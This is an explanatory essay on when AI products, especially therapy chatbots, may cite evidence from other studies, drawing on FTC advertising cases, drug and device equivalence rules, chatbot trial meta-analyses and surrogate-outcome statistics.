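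The company's reply therefore doesn't answer the main objection. Its studies were direct evidence about scores on cognitive tests, but the company borrowed them to support claims about jobs and dementia. Better research on the same tests would still not have been direct evidence for those claims.

### Workado: the same model on different texts

In a more recent FTC case, the AI product used the same model that researchers had tested. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text by subscription for $49 a month and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built the model nor tested the detector on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online.

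The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. Workado's customers mainly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company also promised to detect text from models whose output the students had not used in training. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

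These two figures measure different things. *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges* (Lustigman and Greenbaum, 2026) gives the detector's accuracy as about 53%, but that is the share of AI-written texts it caught. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector correctly identified about 96% of the human ones, since (53.2 + 95.8) ÷ 2 = 74.5. It would then seldom flag human writing as AI-written, but it would miss nearly half of the AI-written texts. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss fits only its performance on AI-written texts. By either figure, 98.3% was far too high for everyday writing.

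In its final order, the FTC barred Workado from claiming that its detectors are effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. This timing requirement matters for products that change often. Advertising lawyers Lustigman and Greenbaum advise companies to record when they last reviewed the evidence for each AI claim, and not to treat a vendor's marketing as proof.

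### The industry's objection

Supplement makers object that the FTC's guidance requires more than the law does. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the industry's main trade association, argues in its *Petition to Clarify Certain Aspects of Health Products Compliance Guidance* that courts have repeatedly accepted tests of single ingredients in place of tests of the whole product.

A good example is the government's case against Bayer over a probiotic that the company said helped defend against occasional constipation, diarrhea, gas and bloating. Bayer relied on studies of one or more of the product's bacterial strains, and some of those studies were in other kinds of patients. The government's expert wanted a randomized, placebo-controlled trial of the full formula, but in 2015 the court sided with Bayer. In another case, the FTC's own expert accepted that a suitable study could test just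 one or more of a product's active ingredients.

The Council for Responsible Nutrition also criticizes the two rulings that the guidance cites to support testing the whole formula. One concerned claims to treat diabetes, for which a stricter standard is reasonable. In the other, the company offered no expert, so the court had only the FTC's side to consider. The law firm Kelley Drye, which has defended a supplement company against the FTC, similarly complains in *Misguided* that the agency's 1998 guidance was more flexible about the kinds of research that count.

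Both critics have an interest in the outcome, but the court decisions are real, and the FTC's orders support part of the objection. Many of those orders let a company rely on trials of an "essentially equivalent product". The advertised product may contain extra ingredients if reliable evidence, generally accepted by experts, indicates that the extra ingredients are unlikely to make the tested ones less effective.

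An AI company would find that condition hard to meet. Pharmacologists know a good deal about how common ingredients interact, but a developer who adds a memory feature or a friendlier personality to a chatbot has no comparable knowledge to draw on. The exception would suit a change like a larger font much better than a change of language model.

### What the FTC enforces now

The guidance still stands, but it does not have the force of law. Xlear, a maker of nasal sprays, sued to establish that the FTC Act doesn't require advertisers to substantiate health claims, or at least doesn't require randomized trials. *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* (Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Utah dismissed the case because no enforcement action against the company was pending. The court did not decide whether the standard exceeds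 the FTC's authority, so another company could raise the same argument in its own defense.

In March 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by the software company Intuit that the FTC must take false-advertising cases to federal court instead of its own administrative judges. The ruling applies only in the court's region, the Fifth Circuit, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard Monthly Update April 2026* (2026).

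The FTC is still bringing enforcement actions. In July 2026, it finalized a $750,000 order against TruHeight over claims that its supplements made children taller (Stern, 2026, *FTC finalizes TruHeight order over supplement growth claims*). It also brought more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities (Fleischaker, 2026, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*). Many of the recent cases involved claims made to other businesses, which get the same protection as consumers.

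The FTC has become more reluctant to restrict AI tools merely because someone could misuse them. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) contrasts that decision with the agency's continued action against false statements about what AI products can do.

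Many of those false statements have little to do with borrowed research. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over a marketing service called "Active Listening". The firms had said the service used conversations picked up by smart devices, but the FTC alleged that they were reselling email lists. Among the AI cases that DiResta describes, Workado's is the clearest example of a company citing a real test result that did not apply to its customers' use. A company that cites a trial of human therapy in the same way has reason to be cautious, but there are still too few AI decisions to show exactly where the limit is.

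### How generic drugs qualify

Drug regulation has a precise rule for borrowing evidence. In the United States, a generic drug normally has the same active ingredient, strength, form and route of administration as the original. Its maker does not have to repeat the clinical trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. Instead, the maker usually gives both versions to a few dozen healthy volunteers at different times and takes a series of blood samples.

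From the samples, researchers calculate each volunteer's total exposure to the drug over time and the peak concentration in the blood. For each measure, they divide the average for the generic by the average for the original. The 90% confidence intervals for both ratios must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, because 125% is 1 divided by 0.8.

This is an equivalence test, in which the maker must show that any difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. It can give a different result from the more familiar test for a significant difference, as three hypothetical generic drugs show.

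| Exposure relative to the original | 90% confidence interval | Does the interval include 100%? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% to 103% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 78% to 104% | Yes | No |
| 110% | 104% to 116% | No | Yes |

The second generic fails, even though the study found no significant difference from the original, because its exposure could plausibly be as low as 78% of the original's. The third passes despite a detectable difference, because the difference is small. A tiny study produces a wide interval, so a generic tested that way is likely to fail, whereas in an ordinary comparison a tiny study makes it easier to report "no significant difference". AI companies that report "no significant difference" for a new version should therefore have to give the interval and the margin.

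The rule is stricter than it looks, because the whole confidence interval has to fit between the limits. Barbara Davit and colleagues at the FDA found in 2009 that, across 2,070 studies of approved generics, total exposure differed from that of the brand-name drug by about 4% on average. The FDA applies tighter limits to drugs where a small change in dose can cause harm, such as the blood thinner warfarin.

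The blood test can replace a new trial because the molecule is the same. When equal amounts reach the blood at a similar rate, pharmacologists have strong grounds to expect equal effects. Without those grounds, even a precisely measured ratio might be irrelevant to the drug's effects.

### Biosimilars: borrowing across diseases

Biological drugs, such as antibodies, come from living cells, and their large molecules vary slightly even between batches from the same factory. A competitor therefore can't make an exact copy, so regulators call its version a biosimilar. The maker first compares the two drugs' structure and behavior in dozens of laboratory tests, then compares drug levels in the blood and immune reactions in people. Regulators have often asked for a clinical trial in one disease as well.

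If the results match, the maker can seek approval for the other diseases the original drug treats, without a trial in each. Regulators call this extrapolation. The maker must justify it for each disease by considering how the drug works in that disease, how the body handles the drug and what side effects those patients are likely to have.

Regulators disagreed about this reasoning when they reviewed a biosimilar of infliximab, an antibody for inflammatory diseases. Its makers had run trials in two diseases of the joints and spine. European regulators approved it in 2013 for Crohn's disease too, but Canadian regulators refused until 2016, partly because the drug might work differently in the gut. In a trial of 220 patients with Crohn's disease, which Byong Duk Ye and colleagues published in 2019, 69% of those given the biosimilar responded, compared with 74% of those given the original.

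That result met the trial's standard, which allowed the biosimilar's response rate to be up to 20 percentage points lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 17 points worse to 7 points better. The result supported the extrapolation, but the trial's margin was too wide to rule out a difference that many patients would care about. In October 2025, the FDA proposed to stop routinely asking for comparative trials of biosimilars' effectiveness, partly because laboratory comparisons can be more sensitive than such trials.

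### Devices and their chains of predicates

Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology can differ, as long as the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions and the data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker often doesn't need to run a clinical trial.

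The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device, so small differences can accumulate. If each new device were 3% worse than the last in some respect, too little for anyone to notice, the tenth in the chain would be about 24% worse than the first. Generic drugs largely avoid this drift because each maker normally compares its product with the original.

The best-known chain led to the DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the hip's predecessors in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013) and found 95 devices across more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many of the implants were failing early. By then, about 93,000 patients worldwide had received an ASR hip.

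Problems can also pass from a predicate to its successors. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in 2023 that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious type of recall were about six times as likely to undergo one themselves. The study was observational, and some device types are riskier than others, so the faulty predicates may not explain the whole difference. But a maker that borrows a predicate's safety record should at least have to account for the predicate's recalls.

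The chain of predicates behind an AI device can start with a product that contains no AI. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues found in 2023 that more than a third of the AI devices they traced descended from such products. A program that finds tumors on a scan may have the same intended use as an older image viewer with fixed rules, but it can fail in different ways, for example on images from a scanner that was rare in its training data.

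In 2025, Branden Lee and colleagues found that 60 of 950 AI devices the FDA had authorized had been recalled, with about 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorization. Most of the devices had no recall, but this is only weak evidence for the 510(k) route, because hospitals may not notice when a program misses a tumor.

### What an equivalence test for a chatbot would measure

A laboratory can measure the active substance in a tablet, and the next tablet from the bottle will contain nearly the same amount. But a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, the earlier conversation, the developer's hidden instructions and, in part, chance. An equivalence test would therefore have to specify the users and the conversations as well as the product.

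A product's score can depend heavily on which conversations are used to test it. Suppose Lindle picks the right exercise for 90% of users who describe their worries clearly, but for only 50% of those who write in fragments and slang. If 80% of the test conversations are clear, Lindle scores 82%. If only half of its real users write clearly, it picks the right exercise for 70% of them, so the test score overstates its accuracy in use. Workado's borrowed figure had much the same fault.

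Researchers can most readily measure fidelity, meaning how closely a product delivers the procedure that the source study tested. Psychotherapy researchers already measure it in human therapists by having trained raters read or listen to sessions and score how closely and skillfully the therapist followed the treatment manual. For Lindle, raters could score its conversations and transcripts from the original trial without knowing which were which. The researchers would decide in advance how much the scores could differ, and would run each test conversation several times because Lindle's replies vary. They would also have to count the sessions that users complete, since the exercises have no effect on people who have stopped using the app.

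A product with high fidelity to the tested treatment may still not have the same effect. For example, a therapist and a chatbot might both tell a patient to visit a crowded shop, but the patient might go only because the therapist will ask about it at the next session. The therapist's presence would then be part of what makes the treatment work, even though it wouldn't appear in a transcript.

In 2010, Christian Webb, Robert DeRubeis and Jacques Barber combined 36 studies of human therapists and found almost no correlation between patients' improvement and how closely therapists had followed the manual (0.02) or how competent they were (0.07). High fidelity is therefore only a weak reason to accept borrowed evidence. The therapists in such studies usually have training and supervision, so their scores may have been too similar to reveal a relationship. A chatbot that leaves out the main technique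 would fall far outside that range, so low fidelity is still a good reason to reject borrowed evidence.

To show equivalence of effect, researchers need to randomly assign people to the original treatment or the product and measure the outcome the seller advertises. This may take more people than testing the product from scratch. If the original treatment improves anxiety by 0.5 standard deviations compared with a waiting list, researchers need about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For the same chance of showing that two equally effective treatments differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 430 in each group.

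Makers of generic drugs save money by replacing a large trial with a cheap blood test, but chatbot companies don't yet have an equivalent test. Until researchers find a measurement of conversations that predicts users' outcomes equally well, a chatbot company will usually do better to test its product against a suitable control group, as some makers of therapy chatbots have done. A full equivalence trial makes sense mainly when the company claims its product is as good as a therapist, or when leaving a control group untreated would be wrong.

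Comparisons of content are more useful for updates, where most of the product stays the same. Suppose Lindle had passed a good trial and its maker then replaced the language model. Raters could compare the old and new versions on the same conversations, and a clear drop in fidelity would be grounds for a new trial. Rare dangers need a separate, much larger test. If the old model mishandles one suicidal message in 1,000 and the new one mishandles three, a test with 1,000 such messages for each could easily miss the difference. The maker should compare each update with the version in the trial rather than with last month's, or small changes could add up, as they did with the hip implants. The same choice of reference model arises under the EU's code for general-purpose AI, which lets developers compare some new models with an accepted one.

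## Therapy chatbots and the evidence for cognitive behavioural therapy

Researchers have tested cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) in hundreds of trials, which makes it an obvious treatment for a chatbot company to cite. They have also tested it as an internet course, as a scripted chatbot and, more recently, as a conversation with a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Readers can therefore compare the effect of CBT from a therapist with its effect from software. Much of the effect is lost without a human helper, and there are too few trials of the newest chatbots to tell how much remains.

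### From the therapist to the internet course

Depression has the most data at every step. In 2023, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 409 trials of CBT for depression. CBT, mostly delivered by a therapist, reduced depression by 0.79 standard deviations compared with usual care or a waiting list.

CBT loses little of its effectiveness online if a person stays involved. In guided internet CBT, patients work through lessons alone while a therapist or coach answers their messages and checks their progress. In 2012, Derek Richards and Thomas Richardson found a pooled effect of 0.78 for computer programs with therapist support. Per Carlbring and colleagues later pooled 20 trials that randomly assigned people with various conditions to internet or face-to-face CBT, and the effects of the two differed by only 0.05 standard deviations. Claims about guided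 programs can therefore rest on trials of those programs rather than on evidence borrowed from face-to-face therapy.

The effect is smaller without a helper. In 2017, Eirini Karyotaki and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 3,876 people from 13 trials and found that unguided internet CBT reduced depression by 0.27 standard deviations. Cuijpers and colleagues reported a higher figure, 0.45, for unguided self-help. By these estimates, the unguided effect is between a third and a little over half of the original.

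The true loss may be smaller, because the trials of guided and unguided programs enrolled different people and used different control groups. Karyotaki and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences in 2021. They found that guided programs lowered scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, by only 0.8 points more than unguided ones, with no clear difference after 6 or 12 months. People with mild depression did about as well without guidance, while those with moderate or severe depression did better with it. An app maker that borrows evidence from guided CBT therefore has a stronger case if its users have mild symptoms.

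### Scripted chatbots and language models

A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree and sends prepared messages based on what the user picks or types. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, includes a meta-analysis of 32 chatbot studies, 17 of them on CBT. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.29 standard deviations. The search for studies ended in May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so nearly all of these chatbots must have relied on scripts or prepared replies. They did about as well as unguided internet CBT, which suggests that presenting the course as a conversation does not make up for the lack of a human helper.

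*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled the trials of each type separately. Rule-based chatbots reduced depression by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). The estimated reduction for chatbots built on language models was larger, at 0.41, but the interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, so those trials are compatible with a very large benefit, no benefit or substantial harm.

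| Form of treatment | Pooled effect on depression | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CBT, mostly with a therapist | 0.79 | Usual care or a waiting list |
| Guided internet CBT | 0.78 | Mostly a waiting list |
| Unguided internet CBT | 0.27 to 0.45 | Usual care or a waiting list |
| Chatbots studied up to 2022, mostly scripted | 0.29 | A waiting list, written information or another activity |
| Chatbots built on language models | 0.41, but possibly anywhere from −0.73 to 1.55 | No treatment, a self-help book or human care |

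A newer meta-analysis, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), is more favorable. It pooled 29 randomized trials with 5,686 adults and found effects of 0.55 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety. It included only people with at least mild symptoms at the start, who have more room to improve. Gong, Yao and colleagues rated the evidence as low certainty on the GRADE scale, mainly because the trials had flaws and their results disagreed.

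Gong and colleagues found no significant difference between scripted chatbots (0.59 for depression) and "AI-based" ones (0.52). But they counted a chatbot as AI-based if it used any machine learning or language processing to interpret messages, so the second figure is not an estimate for language models. It would be poor evidence for a company claiming that language models work as well as scripted chatbots.

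The effects were also smaller at the last follow-up, usually one to three months later. The effect was 0.32 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, and the anxiety result was no longer statistically significant. An advertisement that promises "lasting calm", like the one for the invented chatbot Lindle, relies on the outcome whose evidence Gong and colleagues rated lowest, at very low certainty.

A company that borrows a pooled result should check its prediction interval as well as its confidence interval. The confidence interval is about the average effect across all the chatbots, while the prediction interval estimates where the true effect of another similar chatbot would probably fall. For depression, Gong and colleagues' prediction interval ran from −0.13 to 1.23, so the next CBT chatbot could help a great deal or not at all, even though the average one helps. When they removed five outlying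 trials, the interval no longer included zero, which they took as a sign that future chatbots would perform more consistently. But a company can't know in advance whether its product would be an outlier.

The evidence is weaker for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled eight studies with 1,161 participants and found an effect of 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.15. Unlike the wide intervals for language models, this one is narrow enough to rule out an average benefit of even 0.2, which researchers usually call small. The same meta-analysis found an effect of 0.40 on depression, so a chatbot maker can't assume that CBT's record against one condition carries over to another.

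Published summaries can also make a result look firmer than it is. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports an effect of 0.46 from 11 trials, with a P value of .01, which would normally indicate a statistically significant benefit. But the confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 1.02, which includes zero. The P value and the interval can't both come from the same calculation, and a company that quoted only the P value would overstate the evidence.

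### What the Therabot trial supports

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025). It tested Therabot, a Dartmouth College research project whose developers further trained a language model on therapy dialogues curated by experts.

The researchers recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for the next four.

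The National Elf Service, a website that reviews mental health research, gives the results for each condition in *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*:

| Symptoms | Advantage over the waiting list at 4 weeks | Advantage at 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 3.5 points on the PHQ-9 | 3.7 points |
| Generalized anxiety | 0.84 standard deviations (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
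| Concerns about weight | 0.82 standard deviations (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that symptoms fell by 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorder concerns. News reports and advertisements are more likely to use these percentages, but they compare users with their own starting scores, so they include recovery that would have happened anyway. On the PHQ-9 depression scale, users improved by 6.1 points in four weeks, while people on the waiting list improved by 2.6 points, more than 40% as much, without Therabot.

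Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted participants when something went wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in all, so there was roughly one intervention per 1,000 messages and about one for every four participants. The trial can't show what would have happened to the participants involved if staff hadn't been reading the replies.

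For Therabot itself, the trial is direct evidence that adults with these symptoms improve more in a month with the chatbot, under staff supervision, than on a waiting list. Even this claim needs some caution, because everyone knew which group they were in, about 27% were already receiving other treatment, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapy study may be unusually open to AI. The trial doesn't support claims about teenagers, years of use or use without supervision. According to Dartmouth's own page, the researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous to users in a crisis when clinicians aren't watching.

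For makers of other chatbots, the Therabot trial is mainly a reason to run their own trial. It shows that a chatbot of this general kind can help, which nobody had firmly established before. But a company that gives a general-purpose model a few instructions about CBT has left out both Therabot's specialized training and its staff. If the maker of Lindle cited Therabot's effect of 0.84 on anxiety, an evaluator should ask why that one trial is a better guide than the eight that averaged 0.03. There could be a good answer, since Therabot's participants had clinical symptoms and its technology was newer, but the maker would still have to show that Lindle resembles Therabot more than it resembles the chatbots in those eight trials.

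### When the control group also talks to someone

A waiting-list trial can't show whether the therapy in a therapy chatbot matters. People on a waiting list may do worse than they would otherwise, because they put off looking for help elsewhere. Toshi Furukawa and colleagues found in 2014 that, in trials of CBT for depression, people on waiting lists improved less than people who simply received no treatment. A stronger trial gives the control group something else to talk to.

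Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to nine sessions over three weeks with a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT as a control, or to no treatment. ChatMind also runs on a language model, but it delivers solution-focused therapy, a short treatment built around small next steps, instead of CBT. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell more with either chatbot than with no treatment, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression questionnaire.

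The near tie doesn't prove that the two chatbots are equivalent. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the true difference could plausibly be as large as about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. The participants also knew what they were using, and some were users of another app owned by ChatMind's parent company. But if further trials also find little difference, the benefit may come from putting a problem into words, regular attention or expecting to feel better, and a company could not credit it to the therapy it advertises. Fewer people completed all their sessions with ChatMind (39%) than with ChatGPT (62%).

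A comparison with human therapists was less favourable to a chatbot. Liana Spytska (2025) studied 104 women with anxiety disorders in war zones in Ukraine. Some received daily support from a chatbot called Friend, and the others saw a therapist for an hour three times a week. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with the therapist, depending on the questionnaire. Three sessions a week is unusually intensive, so the gap might be narrower with weekly sessions. The study had no untreated group, so it is also unclear how much of either improvement came from the treatment.

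Pooled data don't settle how a tougher comparison affects the results. In Gong and colleagues' analysis, the effect on anxiety was smaller against active controls (0.18) than against passive ones such as waiting lists (0.28), as one would expect. But the effect on depression was larger against active controls (0.60) than against passive ones (0.49). Neither difference was statistically significant. The analysis also counted treatment as usual as an active control, though it can mean very little treatment.

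### Where the 16% figure comes from

Critics of therapy chatbots often say that only 16% of those built on language models have undergone rigorous clinical testing. *The Unproven Cure*, a blog post (SmarterArticles, 2026), traces the wording to an April 2026 preprint, which cited a 2025 review by Yining Hua and colleagues in *World Psychiatry*.

Hua and colleagues sorted 160 studies of mental health chatbots, published from 2020 to 2024, into three levels. Bench tests check whether the technology works, pilot tests whether people will use it, and efficacy tests whether symptoms improve. Of the studies on language-model chatbots, 16% tested efficacy and 77% were still in early validation. Across studies of all chatbot types, 47% tested efficacy.

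The 16% figure is the share of published studies on these chatbots that measured whether people got better, including trials that found no benefit. It can't be converted into a share of products, because ten studies of one chatbot would count ten times and an app that nobody has studied would not count at all. Since most mental health apps have no published research of their own, the share of products with an efficacy trial is probably below 16%. However, the count stops in 2024, before the Therabot trial.

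Another review, *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, found something similar. Of the 55 papers it covers on language models in mental health care, four (7%) measured treatment-related outcomes. The share rises to about 10% after excluding 14 reviews, surveys and opinion pieces, which could not have tested a treatment. Only two of the four papers included patients with a diagnosis.

The products with the longest research record are leaving the market or changing. The company behind Woebot, a pioneering scripted therapy chatbot, shut down its app in 2025, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. Wysa, originally scripted, now includes generative AI within a controlled framework. Trials of the older Wysa are direct evidence for that version but only borrowed evidence for the current app.

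### Evidence of harm

Small trials can't rule out rare harms, so researchers have looked for them in other ways. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,137 articles and included 119. Of these, 32 were theoretical papers, which named 22 types of harm, including false information, reinforcement of delusions or suicidal thoughts, emotional dependence and loss of privacy. Diel and colleagues describe this theoretical work as speculative because it doesn't establish how often the harms occur or how badly they affect users.

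Another 29 articles tested or observed chatbots as mental health support. In 18 of them, researchers sent the chatbots invented messages and judged the replies. Only two examined conversations with patients. The chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when asked about suicide, but some replies in high-risk situations were inconsistent, incomplete or potentially harmful. TIME reported similar findings from newer research in October 2026. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that the chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to direct people to help.

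Like Common Sense Media's test conversations, these invented messages can't show how often real users are harmed. Most tests also start a new conversation, while real users often have a long history with a chatbot, and its replies can get worse as a conversation goes on. The tests could therefore understate the danger as well as overstate it.

Research on emotional dependence has a different problem, because people who are already lonely or depressed may use chatbots more. Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents. Depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later depression or anxiety. In a randomized trial with 981 participants, the assigned type of chatbot use made no significant difference to outcomes, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

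OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe mental distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT made better or worse.

Evidence of benefit and evidence of harm tend to come from different products. The trials mostly tested specialized chatbots, often with clinicians watching, while most of the worrying reports concern general-purpose chatbots that people used alone. Those reports are relevant to a specialized app that runs on one of the same models, but they don't establish that the app causes the same harm. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that much of what is known about these interactions comes from short studies or company disclosures. In *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), its analyst Greene-Sanders suggests that Congress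 could fund long-term research.

### What companies can claim in the United States

The FDA had not authorized any AI chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026, according to the *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. Yet nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

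Companies can sell therapy apps without FDA authorization because the agency's rules depend largely on what a company says its product is for. Under the FDA's general wellness policy, a company may market a low-risk app for relaxation or stress management without FDA review. If the company says the app treats an anxiety disorder, the app becomes a medical device. Lindle's "lasting calm" is a wellness claim, although many of the people who respond to it will have an anxiety disorder.

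A company that wants its product regulated as a medical device has some precedents, but none for chatbots. In 2024, the FDA cleared Rejoyn for depression and DaylightRx for generalized anxiety. Both are prescription apps that deliver set exercises or lessons alongside a clinician's care. In November 2025, the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The committee only advises the FDA, which authorized no generative AI chatbot for mental health in the following year.

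GAO found two companies that advertise an FDA designation for their chatbots. The designation allows a faster review for a specific medical use, but it doesn't guarantee authorization. A customer could easily mistake it for evidence that the chatbot works. Experts also warned GAO that claims about therapeutic approaches can mislead people into thinking a chatbot offers care comparable to a professional's. "Built on clinically proven methods" is one such claim.

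States have moved faster. Legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). Four laws from 2025 take very different approaches.

| State | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Illinois | AI may not provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions; licensed professionals may use it for support tasks |
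| Nevada | Companies may not present an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and the law limits advertising and the sale of users' data |
| California | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for suicidal users, including referral to crisis services |

Illinois prohibits companies from selling a chatbot as a therapist, even if an excellent trial supports it, and Nevada restricts the claim regardless of the evidence. California's law requires disclosure that a chatbot is AI and, for minors, break reminders and protection from sexual content. It leaves benefit claims to other laws, such as the advertising rules the FTC enforces.

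Utah comes closest to setting a standard of evidence. A company there can gain a legal defense against some charges if it meets several conditions, including testing that its chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Taken literally, this is a demanding test because it requires data on harm from both. If regulators instead accept a few hundred test conversations, the company will again be relying on borrowed evidence, drawn from simulated patients.

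In England, NICE can recommend a product on condition that the company collects more evidence. Hopkin, Coole and colleagues, in *Strength of Evidence to Support Decision-Making*, counted 20 of these conditional recommendations for digital mental health products, 20 recommendations for use only in research and just two for routine use.

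## What medicine learned from surrogate outcomes

Trials often measure something quicker or cheaper to track than the result people care about. A cancer trial may record whether tumors shrink instead of how long patients live. A company that cites such a trial borrows evidence across the outcome link. The maker of Lindle, the invented anxiety chatbot, does this when it promises "lasting calm" based on last-day ratings. Medicine has long experience with this kind of borrowing. Regulators have approved hundreds of drugs based on stand-in measures, and researchers have later checked whether patients lived longer or felt better.

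### When a measure qualifies as a surrogate

A final outcome is a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions or survives", in the words of Robert Temple, a longtime FDA official. A surrogate outcome is one that researchers use in its place to judge a treatment. For example, they may measure blood pressure instead of strokes. In AI, a benchmark score may stand in for usefulness at work. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) calls a surrogate valid if a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the treatment's effect on the final outcome. Correlation alone is not enough, because a blood test can help doctors diagnose a disease or predict its course even if changing the test result does nothing for the patient.

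The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a surrogate outcome in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of the same hypothesis about the final outcome. Researchers check this with four conditions, which Molenberghs writes in symbols in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). Z is the treatment, S is the surrogate, T is the final outcome, and f(T | Z) is the distribution of final outcomes among people who receive treatment Z.

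1. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the final outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate and the final outcome go together: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. For people with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the final outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The last condition requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. If two groups of patients end up with the same blood pressure, one with a drug and the other without it, they should have strokes at the same rate. If the drug group has more strokes, the drug is doing harm that a blood pressure reading can't detect.

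Few treatments meet this condition exactly, because most act on the body in several ways. A single trial can't establish that a treatment meets it, since researchers may find no remaining difference only because the trial was too small. The trial would also have to record the final outcome, so it could show only that the surrogate worked for a treatment whose real effect was already known, while surrogates are meant to judge treatments whose real effect is unknown.

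### Individual-level and trial-level association

Later statisticians began comparing many trials. They distinguish two kinds of association, which *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) defines. Individual-level association means that patients with better surrogate values have better final outcomes, after adjusting for treatment. Trial-level association means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the final outcome.

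In a study of patients with kidney failure, a blood measurement predicted survival, but raising it with a drug did not reduce deaths. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming described the study in a talk that appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). These patients are often anemic, and doctors track their hematocrit, the share of their blood made up of red cells. Patients whose hematocrit was 10 points higher had about a 30% lower risk of death. A high dose of the drug Epogen raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose did, so researchers could have expected at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the death rate was about 30% higher with the high dose. Fleming thought blood clots were part of the reason.

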